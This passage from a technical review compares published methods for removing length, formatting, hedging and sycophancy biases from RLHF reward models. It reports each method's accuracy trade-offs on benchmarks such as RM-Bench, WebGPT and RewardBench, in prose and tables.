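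Fein and colleagues tested this with 64 candidate answers per prompt. On AlpacaEval prompts, the regression reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04, as intended. Within prompts, the average size rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and four of the five models ended up favouring shorter answers. The projection, with a new probe built from AlpacaEval responses, reduced the within-prompt figure to 0.04. The regression's effect within prompts may also help explain why it overcorrected FsfairX on RM-Bench, where both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* also tests published length corrections, but after a language model optimises against them.

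On maths problems, the projection raised the average accuracy of the selected answers from 62.1% to 62.8%, while the regression lowered it to 61.2%. Almost all of the projection's gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. Using the projection to remove the remaining length bias from the four newer models changed their accuracy by 0.2 points or less.

### Biases that resist a linear correction

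The projection also worked on some biases other than length. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. After Fein and colleagues removed a direction for hedged language, the penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. They also reduced the preference for answers in particular list positions in some models, but not all.

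The strength of the correction, α, matters when a feature carries useful information. Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer, then measured the correlation between the confidence level the reward model preferred and whether the model was right. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1, then dropped to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at α = 1, because the projection removed a signal the model had been using well.

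The method worked poorly on sycophancy, here the tendency to favour responses that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues used prompts in which the user suggests an answer, and removed the direction that separates agreement from disagreement. On one set of questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted wrong suggestions less often (16.0%, down from 36.5%), but on questions it would otherwise get wrong, it also accepted correct suggestions less often (16.8%, down from 57.0%). On the maths problems, AllenAI-Llama-8B accepted wrong suggestions more often than before (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and correct ones much less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

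Agreement with a user's suggestion, like word overlap in NLI, is partly relevant, because the suggestion is sometimes right and a reward model that ignores it loses that information. The reward models also seem to represent agreement with right and wrong suggestions similarly. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the models' activations to tell the two apart, and most did only slightly better than chance, so there was no single direction whose removal would discourage only agreement with wrong suggestions.

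## Reward models retrained to ignore length or style

Some methods remove a reward model's length bias during training instead of adjusting its scores afterwards. Two of the studies below test such methods by measuring accuracy on held-out preference pairs from the training distribution, the closest equivalent of matched MNLI accuracy. The retrained models lost accuracy on pairs where the preferred response was longer and gained it where the preferred response was shorter. The change in overall accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 1.4.

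### Separate scores for quality and length

*Loose Lips Sink Ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) brought product of experts from NLI to reward models. A main expert scores how well a response meets the user's intent, and a second expert captures the length bias. The method adds noise to the second expert to make it harder for it to use the response's meaning, which leaves length as an easy cue.

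A preference pair has only two possible outcomes, so multiplying the experts' probabilities and rescaling them amounts to adding their rewards:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = σ(Δr_main + Δr_length),

where Δr is the lead that an expert gives y₁ over y₂. Suppose the main expert is still undecided and the length expert gives the longer response a lead of 2. If annotators preferred the longer response, the gradient on the main expert's lead has size 1 − σ(2) = 0.12. If they preferred the shorter one, it has size 0.88, so the bias-conflicting pair counts about seven times as much in training.

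Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, used product of experts as a baseline. They trained two language models by reinforcement learning and averaged each model's scores on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. One model averaged 63.1 with product of experts and 63.3 with an uncorrected reward model, while the other averaged 57.9 and 56.9. These benchmarks test the resulting language models, so they don't show how accurately the reward model ranks responses.

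*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses one network with two output layers, or heads, that share the same internal representation and score quality and length separately. Extra loss terms push the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's correlation with length towards one. ODIN discards the length head before reinforcement learning, so only the quality score guides the language model.

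Two later studies retrained ODIN and measured its accuracy on held-out preferences. One found a clear loss and the other found almost none.

### Letting the prompt decide how much length counts

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier length corrections lowered accuracy because they treated length the same way for every prompt. For example, someone who asks for an explanation "like I'm five" may want a long answer, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy probably wants a short one.

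Their method, ALBM, also has a quality head and a length head, but it keeps both. A third head reads only the prompt and sets a weight w(x) for length:

r(x, y) = r_quality(x, y) + w(x) · r_length(x, y).

Suppose the longer of two responses scores 0.5 lower on quality and 1 higher on length. It loses by 0.3 if length has a weight of 0.2, but wins by 0.3 if the weight is 0.8.

The main loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the combined reward. Three other terms keep the heads distinct. The first trains each head to predict the preferred response on its own. The second works like ODIN's correlation terms, and the third makes the two heads' weights orthogonal, so they use different directions in the shared representation.

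Bu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B on the WebGPT preference data. They compared ALBM with ODIN and with training on balanced data, in which the chosen response is longer than the rejected one as often as it is shorter, and by the same amounts. The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out WebGPT pairs, converted from failure rates where necessary.

| Method | All pairs | Preferred response longer | Preferred response shorter | Correlation of reward with length |
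|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62.2 | 80.6 | 35.8 | 0.51 |
| Balanced data | 59.1 | 55.7 | 62.8 | −0.11 |
| ODIN | 57.9 | 54.9 | 61.0 | −0.07 |
| ALBM | 63.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 | −0.02 |

The uncorrected model's scores imply that about 59% of the pairs are bias-aligned. ODIN lost 25.6 points on those and gained 25.1 on the rest, so it would break even only if about half the pairs were aligned. ALBM lost 11.0 points and gained 17.6, so it would break even at 61%, just above the estimated share. Its overall gain of one point would become a loss on data where the longer answer is preferred slightly more often.

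These results don't show why the earlier methods lost accuracy. Bu and colleagues call a pair "length-sensitive" if annotators preferred the longer response, regardless of the prompt. Any correction that weakens a preference for length will tend to lose accuracy on such pairs, even if the right length is the same for every prompt.

Bu and colleagues tested the explanation more directly in a second experiment. They took questions from four Reddit forums, on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, and changed the lengths of the answers. To measure how much each model depended on length, they compared its accuracy when the chosen answer was lengthened and the rejected one shortened with its accuracy after the opposite change. Across the forums, ALBM's dependence on length followed the correlation between length and human ratings more closely than that of ODIN or the uncorrected model. This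 is evidence, though from only four forums, that the weight adapts to the kind of question.

ALBM's near-zero correlation with length across all responses is also misleading, because accuracy is still 16 points higher when the preferred response is longer. As with the regression in the previous section, pooling responses to different prompts can hide a bias within each prompt.

The overall gain did not hold in most other settings. The table shows percentage accuracy on two other preference datasets and for two other base models. RM-static contains dialogue preferences, and Stack contains technical questions.

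| Setting | No correction | Balanced data | ODIN | ALBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-static | 63.4 | 63.3 | 63.1 | 65.1 |
| Stack | 60.7 | 54.2 | 54.4 | 59.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 64.5 | 61.0 | 60.2 | 63.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 63.3 | 57.6 | 58.7 | 62.9 |

ALBM beat the other two corrections every time but scored below the uncorrected model in three of these four settings. Bu and colleagues do not report how much scores varied across training runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

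GPT-4o compared the language models after reinforcement learning. It preferred the one trained with ALBM to the one trained with the uncorrected reward model in 37% of comparisons and ranked it lower in 28%. Against the same uncorrected baseline, the ODIN model won 28% and lost 31%, and the balanced-data model won 25% and lost 45%. The average response was 198 tokens before reinforcement learning. Afterward, it was 261 tokens without correction, 228 with ALBM and 125 with balanced data.

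### Fitting the shape of the length bias

ODIN's penalty uses a linear correlation, but reward may not rise steadily with length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, learn the shape of the relation first and then remove it. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, which picks up the length bias.
2. Train a tiny network of about 6,400 parameters to predict the reward from response length alone. Its loss is −|ρ(r, r̂)|, where ρ is the correlation between the actual reward r and the predicted reward r̂.
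3. Continue training the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss plus |ρ(r, r̂)|, which penalises any remaining link with the predicted reward. Every eight steps, training switches between the two networks, so the prediction keeps up with the changing bias.

In one fitted curve, reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and fell slightly in places. A linear penalty would subtract as much reward for an increase from 200 to 300 tokens as for one from 0 to 100, although the model shows little length bias in the longer range.

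Zhao and colleagues trained on RM-static and tested on about 5,000 held-out pairs from the same dataset, 58% of which are bias-aligned. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Base model | Method | All pairs | Preferred response longer | Preferred response shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No correction | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Length penalty | 70.5 | 79.8 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ODIN | 70.1 | 78.6 | 59.5 |
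| Qwen2.5-7B | FiMi-RM | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 |
| Gemma2-9B | No correction | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
| Gemma2-9B | Length penalty | 67.3 | 79.4 | 51.8 |
| Gemma2-9B | ODIN | 67.8 | 76.8 | 56.7 |
| Gemma2-9B | FiMi-RM | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

FiMi-RM comes closest to equal accuracy on the two kinds of pair, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. With about 5,000 test pairs, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so most of the overall differences could be chance. The shifts in accuracy between the two kinds of pair are far too large to be chance.

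ODIN matched the uncorrected model on Qwen and beat it by 1.4 points on Gemma, but it lost 4.3 points in Bu and colleagues' main experiment. The two studies corrected at very different strengths. On aligned pairs, ODIN lost only two to four points in the Qwen and Gemma experiments but more than 25 on WebGPT, where the debiased model ended up more accurate when the preferred response was shorter than when it was longer. Knowing which method a study used therefore gives little idea of how much accuracy the method loses, unless the study also reports how strongly it corrected.

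Zhao and colleagues argue that the lower accuracy on aligned pairs is not a loss of ability. A model that ranked responses purely by length would score 100% on those pairs without understanding any of them. The same objection applies to Utama and colleagues' view of NLI debiasing, and the gains on conflicting pairs support it. But this doesn't show that every lost point came from the shortcut. On Qwen, the Bradley-Terry loss rose from 0.530 to 0.566 during the third stage, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the removal of length as a cue. They also acknowledge that people sometimes ask for detail, so the ideal correlation between length and reward may not be zero.

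The debiased reward models selected better responses by AlpacaEval's measures. When the reward models picked the best of eight candidate answers, Qwen's length-controlled win rate rose from 68.3% to 72.6% with FiMi-RM and to 71.4% with ODIN. The non-linear curve accounted for only part of FiMi-RM's gain, since replacing the small network with a straight line still gave 71.7%. Correlation ignores scale and offset, so penalising correlation with a straight-line function of length is equivalent to penalising correlation with length itself, much as ODIN does. A polynomial curve scored 67.1%, below the uncorrected model.

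### Making length unpredictable from the representation

Li and colleagues remove information about the bias from the reward model's internal representation, whatever form the relation takes. Their method, DIR, aims to maximise

I(preference; prompt and responses) − λ I(preference; b),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and b records which response in the pair is longer. The number λ sets how strongly training discourages reliance on length.

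Neither term is practical to calculate exactly. For the first, DIR uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. For the second, it trains a small classifier to predict b from H, the difference between the two responses' final representations, and adds to the reward model's loss

λ · [average of log q(bᵢ | Hᵢ) − average of log q(bⱼ | Hᵢ)],

where q is the classifier's probability, i is a pair and j runs over all pairs in the batch. The bracket measures how much better the classifier predicts a pair's own label than a label taken from any pair in the batch. If the representation doesn't reveal which response is longer, the bracket is zero. The theory treats it as an upper limit on the mutual information, but this requires a classifier that predicts length well, so DIR updates the classifier continually.

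Li and colleagues measured accuracy on RM-Bench, where the correct response is more elaborate in Easy pairs and plainer in Hard pairs. The models in the first four rows of the table were trained on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset to which they had added flattering phrases for a separate test. Those in the last two rows were trained on Skywork preference data and show the effect of increasing λ. All models start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

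| Training data | Length correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, 40% of data altered | None | 89.0 | 72.8 | 39.9 |
| HelpSteer3, 40% of data altered | λ = 1 | 88.7 | 72.4 | 44.3 |
| HelpSteer3, 80% of data altered | None | 88.8 | 71.0 | 37.6 |
| HelpSteer3, 80% of data altered | λ = 1 | 87.7 | 73.1 | 44.8 |
| Skywork | λ = 1 | 88.9 | 73.6 | 47.9 |
| Skywork | λ = 10 | 74.9 | 71.3 | 64.4 |

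At λ = 1, the correction gained four to seven points on Hard and lost at most one on Easy, a much better trade-off than most post-hoc corrections. But it left most of the bias in place. On Skywork data, the correlation between reward and length on RM-Bench fell only from 0.53 to 0.47.

Raising λ from 1 to 10 improved DIR's overall RM-Bench score by less than 0.8 points, while moving about 15 points of accuracy from Easy pairs to Hard ones. The mean of Easy, Normal and Hard rose from 70.13 to 70.18, and the mean of the four domains rose from 69.35 to 70.12. Li and colleagues seem to have averaged the two settings differently, because they report the first kind of mean for λ = 10 (70.18, DIR's highest reported score) and the second for λ = 1 (69.35).

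On RM-Bench, λ = 10 did better than λ = 1. But accuracy on RewardBench peaked at λ = 1 and dropped significantly at λ = 10, which Li and colleagues describe as overcorrection.

DIR also reduced a formatting bias that Li and colleagues planted in the training data. They added pairs in which the preferred response differed from the other only by bold text or a list. Although these pairs made up about 2% of the data, an ordinary reward model trained on it preferred bold text in 89.0% of test pairs and lists in 92.5%. DIR reduced both figures to about 52% or less. On RewardBench, DIR lost 5.3 points on one of the four sections and gained 6.5 to 8.7 on the others.

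Deleting the planted pairs also removed the preference for formatting, but accuracy fell by four to eight points on each of the four sections. Losing 2% of the training data is unlikely to lower accuracy that much, especially when the deleted labels were false. The drop may instead reflect large differences between training runs. If so, chance may also explain some of DIR's gains.

### Training on deliberately worsened responses

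A reward model can also learn to avoid a shortcut from new training examples, as NLI models did from HANS-like sentences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They selected preference pairs in which neither response showed the feature, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it, and kept the original chosen response as the preferred one. They fine-tuned four existing reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature, sometimes mixed with ordinary preference pairs.

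The test used about 100 pairs of answers per feature. The answers in each pair differed mainly in that feature, and each pair received three human judgments. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which it disagrees with the human majority. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

Comparing the two measures shows whether the changes were improvements. If skew falls by s points and miscalibration by m, then (s + m)/2 points of the shift away from the feature corrected errors and (s − m)/2 introduced them. The last two columns of the table give these net figures as percentages of all pairs.

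| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration | Errors corrected | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 | 26 | 4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 | 21 | 4 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 | 9 | 6 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 | 2 | 6 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 | 3 | 7 |

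The improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon, whose intervals exclude zero. For length, the fine-tuned models chose the longer answer less often whether or not people preferred it. People preferred the longer answer in 33.7% of pairs, so the figures imply that accuracy fell by about 18 points on those pairs and rose by about 14 on the others.

The retrained models did slightly worse on structure and sycophancy, which Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute to overcorrection. The original models already favored structured answers about as often as people did, and favored sycophantic ones less often than people did. The new training pairs always put the added feature in the rejected response, so the model learns to penalize the feature, when the aim was for it to ignore the feature. This helps with vagueness, which people rarely want, but does harm with lists, which people often prefer.

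Average RewardBench scores stayed about the same. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained one model against length, jargon and vagueness together, its average score fell by about 0.9%. They did not report accuracy on held-out preference pairs, so the effect on matched data is unknown.

### Reweighting the training data to meet a benchmark target

*Patterning in Practice* reweights the existing preference pairs. It sets a target for the model's losses on RM-Bench, then calculates the weights that should produce it. One target, (2, −1, −2) for Easy, Normal and Hard, raises the loss on Easy pairs and lowers it on the other two. The higher Easy loss is deliberate, because a model that relies less on length and formatting should do worse on pairs where those features point to the right answer.

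The method estimates the effect of each training pair from many slightly altered versions of the trained model. If the versions with a low loss on one pair also tend to have a low loss on Hard, giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. These estimates form a matrix χ, with a row for each benchmark loss and a column for each training pair. The weight of pair j is then

ρⱼ = 1 + α(χ⁺ dμ)ⱼ,

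where dμ is the target, χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ, and α sets the strength. The pseudo-inverse finds the smallest overall change in weights that should meet the target. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs the retraining swapped the chosen and rejected responses.

The experiments used Gemma 2 9B and 74,508 Skywork pairs. A second, finer target specified 15 losses, divided by difficulty and prompt type, to raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss separately for each type. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over five training runs.

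| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Target with 3 losses | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Target with 15 losses | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The simpler target raised accuracy on Hard by 14 points and lowered it on Easy by about as much, leaving the average almost unchanged. The finer one gained 10.2 points on Hard and lost 5.6 on Easy, but it lost three times as much on RewardBench 2. RM-Bench is a poor test here because the method used losses on it to choose the weights. RewardBench 2 is more independent, but the researchers consulted it when choosing the targets and their strength.

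As a side effect, the simpler target sharply reduced accuracy on harmless requests that a model should answer. Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, and even Normal accuracy fell from 92.2% to 75.4%. In these pairs, the right response is a full answer and the wrong one is usually a short refusal, so preferring the longer response is often correct.

In 2,112 training pairs, a short refusal had been rejected in favor of an answer at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, and more than a quarter had swapped labels. Resetting their weights to 1 and retraining reduced the accuracy loss from 44.1 to 13.3 points on Easy pairs and from 16.8 to 4.5 points on Normal pairs, while the overall gain on Hard pairs stayed the same. Most of the accuracy loss was therefore avoidable and came from these pairs, which made up about 3% of the training data.

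The researchers also tried weights based on length alone. These overcorrected, leaving Hard accuracy above Easy accuracy, and lowered RewardBench 2 scores much more. The patterning weights for the simpler target correlate only weakly with length differences (−0.23), so they reflect more than length.

Estimating the effects took about 2,000 hours on high-end GPUs. The resulting weights could be reused within the same model family, where the simpler target raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for the 27B model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was only 2.8 points (standard error 1.6).

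### Training on pairs of equal quality

Counterfactual pairs that penalise a feature can overcorrect. Ties avoid this by teaching the model that the feature makes no difference. A tie is a pair of responses that are equally good but differ in the shortcut, and training treats either one as the winner with equal probability. If m is the model's reward lead for one response over the other, the average loss on a tie is

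−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

which is lowest at m = 0.

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) study which ties are worth including, since each one adds to the cost of training. The gradient of the loss on a tie has size ½ tanh(|m|/2), where m is the gap between the model's scores for the two responses. It is zero when the scores are already equal, 0.05 when m is 0.2 and 0.38 when m is 2. The rule that follows is to train first on the preference data alone, score all candidate ties with the resulting model, and keep those with the largest gaps. Moya and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the model and the ties, no other rule based only on the gaps does better on average, at least for small changes in training.

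They tested the rule on two artificial tasks with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained by DPO. In the first task, the model recommends one of two hotels. Details such as the building's age don't affect a hotel's quality, but they predict the better hotel in the training data. In the second task's training data, the safer response usually contains more emojis. The test data reverses both correlations. In the hotel task, accuracy was 92.1% with 500 ties selected by the rule and 74.6% with 500 ties chosen at random. In the emoji task, it was 68.4% and 59.3%, respectively.

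The main results don't include accuracy on test data with the original correlations, so they can't show whether debiasing lowered it. Emojis are also easy to remove without changing a response's quality, whereas ties for length would need longer and shorter versions that people consider equally good, which is much harder to guarantee.

### Changes by type of pair

When 58 or 59% of preference pairs are bias-aligned, a correction has to gain about 1.4 points on conflicting pairs for each point it loses on aligned ones to keep overall accuracy from falling. ODIN on WebGPT gained only one point for each point lost, which explains its large drop in overall accuracy. ODIN on Gemma gained more than two, and its overall accuracy rose.

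The table gives changes in percentage points relative to the uncorrected model, except where stated. For RM-Bench, aligned means Easy and conflicting means Hard. A dash means the study's main results don't include that figure.

| Method | Test data | Aligned pairs | Conflicting pairs | Matched preferences, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | WebGPT | −24.9 | +27.0 | −3.2 |
| ODIN | WebGPT | −25.6 | +25.1 | −4.3 |
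| ODIN | RM-static, Qwen | −2.1 | +2.6 | −0.1 |
| ODIN | RM-static, Gemma | −4.1 | +9.1 | +1.4 |
| ALBM | WebGPT | −11.0 | +17.6 | +1.0 |
| FiMi-RM | RM-static, Qwen | −7.1 | +8.8 | −0.4 |
| FiMi-RM | RM-static, Gemma | −11.8 | +18.8 | +0.9 |
| DIR, λ = 1 | RM-Bench, 40% of training data altered | −0.4 | +4.4 | – |
| DIR, λ = 1 | RM-Bench, 80% of training data altered | −1.0 | +7.2 | – |
| DIR, λ = 10 compared with λ = 1 | RM-Bench | −14.1 | +16.5 | – |
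| Counterfactual pairs, length | Human-judged pairs | about −18 | about +14 | – |
| Patterning, 3 losses | RM-Bench | −14.0 | +14.2 | – |
| Patterning, 15 losses | RM-Bench | −5.6 | +10.2 | – |
| Selected ties compared with random ties | Hotel task | – | +17.5 | – |
| Selected ties compared with random ties | Emoji task | – | +9.1 | – |

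## What happens to other reward biases when one is corrected

In NLI, debiasing against one shortcut had unpredictable effects on others, and on tasks with two planted shortcuts it sometimes made the model rely entirely on the second. In reward models, edits aimed at one bias often weaken others, but in one training experiment a length penalty made a language model more confident and less accurate. A standard preference benchmark could have missed that change because it uses fixed responses, not the ones a language model learns to give.

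### Seven biases and three benchmarks

BiasReducer, a method by Liu and colleagues, can correct seven biases: length, unnecessary verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confident wording, hedging, and sycophancy. It changes only the reward model's last layer, whose weights w turn the internal representation h into a score. For each attribute a, an encoder estimates how strongly a response shows it, and C_a is the direction in which h varies with that estimate. The edit subtracts λ times the component of w along C_a, which has the same effect on the score as the projection in *One Bias After Another*. At λ = 1, the score no longer correlates with the estimated attribute in the data used to fit the edit. BiasReducer tries twelve values of λ between 0.125 and 2 and keeps the one that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on 13,172 held-out preference pairs by more than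 two points. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by their influence on the scores and combines up to four edits, without using the preference labels.

Liu and colleagues tested five reward models on three benchmarks. The first consists of RM-Bench's Hard pairs, in which the wrong response is more elaborate. The second, Arena-StyleConflict, has 1,000 pairs in which real users rejected a response that was at least 1.3 times as long as the one they preferred and had at least as much Markdown. The third consists of seven subsets from JudgeBiasBench, one each for length, authority, beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. RRM is an existing method that retrains the model with additional constructed pairs.

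| Benchmark | Original | RRM | BiasReducer, one edit | BiasReducer, up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Hard pairs | 52.5 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

Every reward model improved on every benchmark, with either one edit or several. On the Hard pairs, the gain with several edits was largest in chat (18.7 points) and smallest in safety (5.1 points), where accuracy was already 84.7%. A few individual scores fell slightly, though. For example, InternLM2's accuracy on mathematics fell from 66.8% to 65.9%.

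But the first two benchmarks contain only bias-conflicting pairs. A model that always chose the shorter response would score 100% on Arena-StyleConflict, so a higher score there could come from overcorrection. Liu and colleagues don't report accuracy on RM-Bench's Easy pairs, where style corrections usually lower accuracy.

Their results for GRM-8B suggest that editing can considerably reduce accuracy on ordinary preferences. A single edit at full strength (λ = 1) raised this model's accuracy by 22.8 points on the Hard pairs and 22.0 on Arena-StyleConflict, while the weaker edit that BiasReducer selected raised it by only 9.2 and 8.4. BiasReducer selects the strongest edit that the cap allows, so the full-strength edit almost certainly lowered accuracy on ordinary preferences by more than two points. The results don't include the loss under the selected edits, so the cap is the only evidence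 on general accuracy.

The JudgeBiasBench experiment cannot show whether one bias replaces another, although the benchmark seems the best suited to doing so. BiasReducer chooses its edits separately for each of the seven subsets, so a model edited for the length subset may never be tested on the sycophancy subset. The published average over the subsets could also hide a loss on one of them.

### One edit applied everywhere

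Liu and colleagues also applied the sycophancy edit alone to each reward model and tested it on all three benchmarks. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Reward model | RM-Bench, Hard pairs | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +4.4 | +6.1 | +1.3 |
| GRM-3B | +4.0 | +8.5 | +6.6 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.7 | −1.3 | −1.4 |
| InternLM2-7B | +0.9 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
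| GRM-8B | +11.0 | +11.5 | +3.1 |

In three of the five models, an edit meant to correct sycophancy also improved accuracy by 4 to 12 points on pairs that test length and formatting. These gains are larger than most NLI methods achieved on untargeted shortcuts. In Mistral-7B, the same edit made everything slightly worse.

The spill-over most likely occurs because these attributes appear together in preference data, so the direction for one also captures part of another. The encoder's estimates are also imprecise, with an average correlation of 0.55 with direct text measurements of the attributes, such as word counts. For Qwen3-1.7B, BiasReducer ranked sycophancy first on the RM-Bench pairs. An edit's name therefore does not reliably indicate what it corrects. These results also do not show that the edit worked on sycophancy itself, which resisted the linear probes described earlier.

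Other gains were narrow. For Mistral-7B, the edit that performed best on held-out preference data raised accuracy by 19.6 points on Arena-StyleConflict and 5.7 on the Hard pairs, but lowered it by 0.3 points on JudgeBiasBench.

Liu and colleagues also trained two small language models with the Mistral reward model, once with its original weights and once with several edits. They used Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged the responses to 100 new prompts.

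| Language model | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessarily verbose | Sycophantic | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

Verbosity and sycophancy fell together, with no clear loss of quality. On 100 prompts, the number of sycophantic responses fell by four for Qwen and eight for Llama. Liu and colleagues also had the judge check for unsupported confidence, but they give no results for it.

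### Targeted training compared with more training

Retraining makes it harder to attribute a gain, because extra preference data may improve a reward model whatever the data contain. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, included a control for this. They trained a language model to describe, in plain words, which behaviours a reward model favours. They then checked each description by adding the behaviour to one response and removing it from another. For RM-Mistral-7B, this turned up six suspicious preferences:

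- padding that repeats the same content
- polished, prestigious language
- repeating the user's own context
- broadening the answer beyond the question
- assertive wording
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

To correct such preferences, He and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite rejected responses to add the behaviour, and they left the chosen responses unchanged. After filtering, each reward model had between 528 and 811 of these pairs, and the researchers mixed them with an equal number of ordinary pairs. The control received the same total amount of preference data, all of it ordinary.

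The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first five score columns are categories of RewardHackBench, a test of responses aimed at winning undeserved reward. JudgeBench measures general ability to recognise the better answer.

| Reward model | Extra training | Surface features | Broken reasoning | Sycophancy | Off-topic | Style | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
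| FsfairX | None | 81.8 | 77.1 | 68.6 | 53.5 | 74.6 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| FsfairX | Ordinary | 83.3 | 77.1 | 66.2 | 69.5 | 79.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| FsfairX | Targeted | 85.9 | 81.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 78.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral | None | 81.3 | 77.9 | 77.6 | 47.3 | 72.0 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| RM-Mistral | Ordinary | 86.4 | 79.3 | 72.4 | 69.5 | 75.6 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| RM-Mistral | Targeted | 83.3 | 84.3 | 78.6 | 74.3 | 75.1 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
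| Skywork | None | 79.3 | 77.9 | 79.5 | 69.0 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| Skywork | Ordinary | 79.8 | 77.9 | 76.2 | 74.8 | 79.8 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| Skywork | Targeted | 80.8 | 77.9 | 77.1 | 74.8 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

Ordinary data that did not target the biases produced much of the improvement. On RewardHackBench as a whole, FsfairX rose from 70.2% to 74.8% with ordinary data and to 77.8% with targeted data, so ordinary data accounted for about 60% of the gain. The share was similar for Skywork and about 70% for RM-Mistral. In NLI, untargeted methods also produced more than half of BERT's gain on HANS in one set of experiments. Targeted data mattered more on JudgeBiasBench, where it added four to five points beyond the gain from ordinary data for FsfairX and RM-Mistral.

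The gains from the targeted pairs don't closely match the biases they target. Compared with the control, accuracy on broken reasoning rose by four to five points in FsfairX and RM-Mistral, although the method aims at superficial preferences. Accuracy on style, which seems much closer to the target, didn't improve in any model. One possible explanation is that the pairs teach the model to attend to substance generally, because each one contrasts a better answer with a worse one made to look good.

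On sycophancy, however, ordinary training lowered accuracy in all three reward models. Targeted training reversed the loss in FsfairX and RM-Mistral but only part of it in Skywork. Skywork ended 2.4 points below its starting score on sycophancy and 0.5 points below on style. The percentages are consistent with 210 sycophancy pairs and 193 style pairs, so those losses are about five pairs and one pair.

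General accuracy changed little. JudgeBench scores rose by 1.7 points for FsfairX and fell by 1.3 for RM-Mistral and 0.4 for Skywork. FsfairX's three scores are consistent with 205, 208 and 211 correct answers out of 350, so a one-point difference is three or four pairs. He and colleagues report a single score per setting, and none of these changes is large enough to establish a cost or a benefit.

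### How to tell substitution from success

Accuracy on fixed pairs says little about what a language model will do when it trains on the corrected scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* therefore classifies corrections by their effect on the trained language model. It compares two such models, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, and measures two quantities:

- ΔJ, the change in the average true quality of the responses.
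- Δⱼ, the change in the average amount of some other spurious feature j, such as confident wording when the correction targets length.

A feature is spurious here if it gives no information about true quality once the prompt and the other features are known. The two quantities give six outcomes.

| True quality | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
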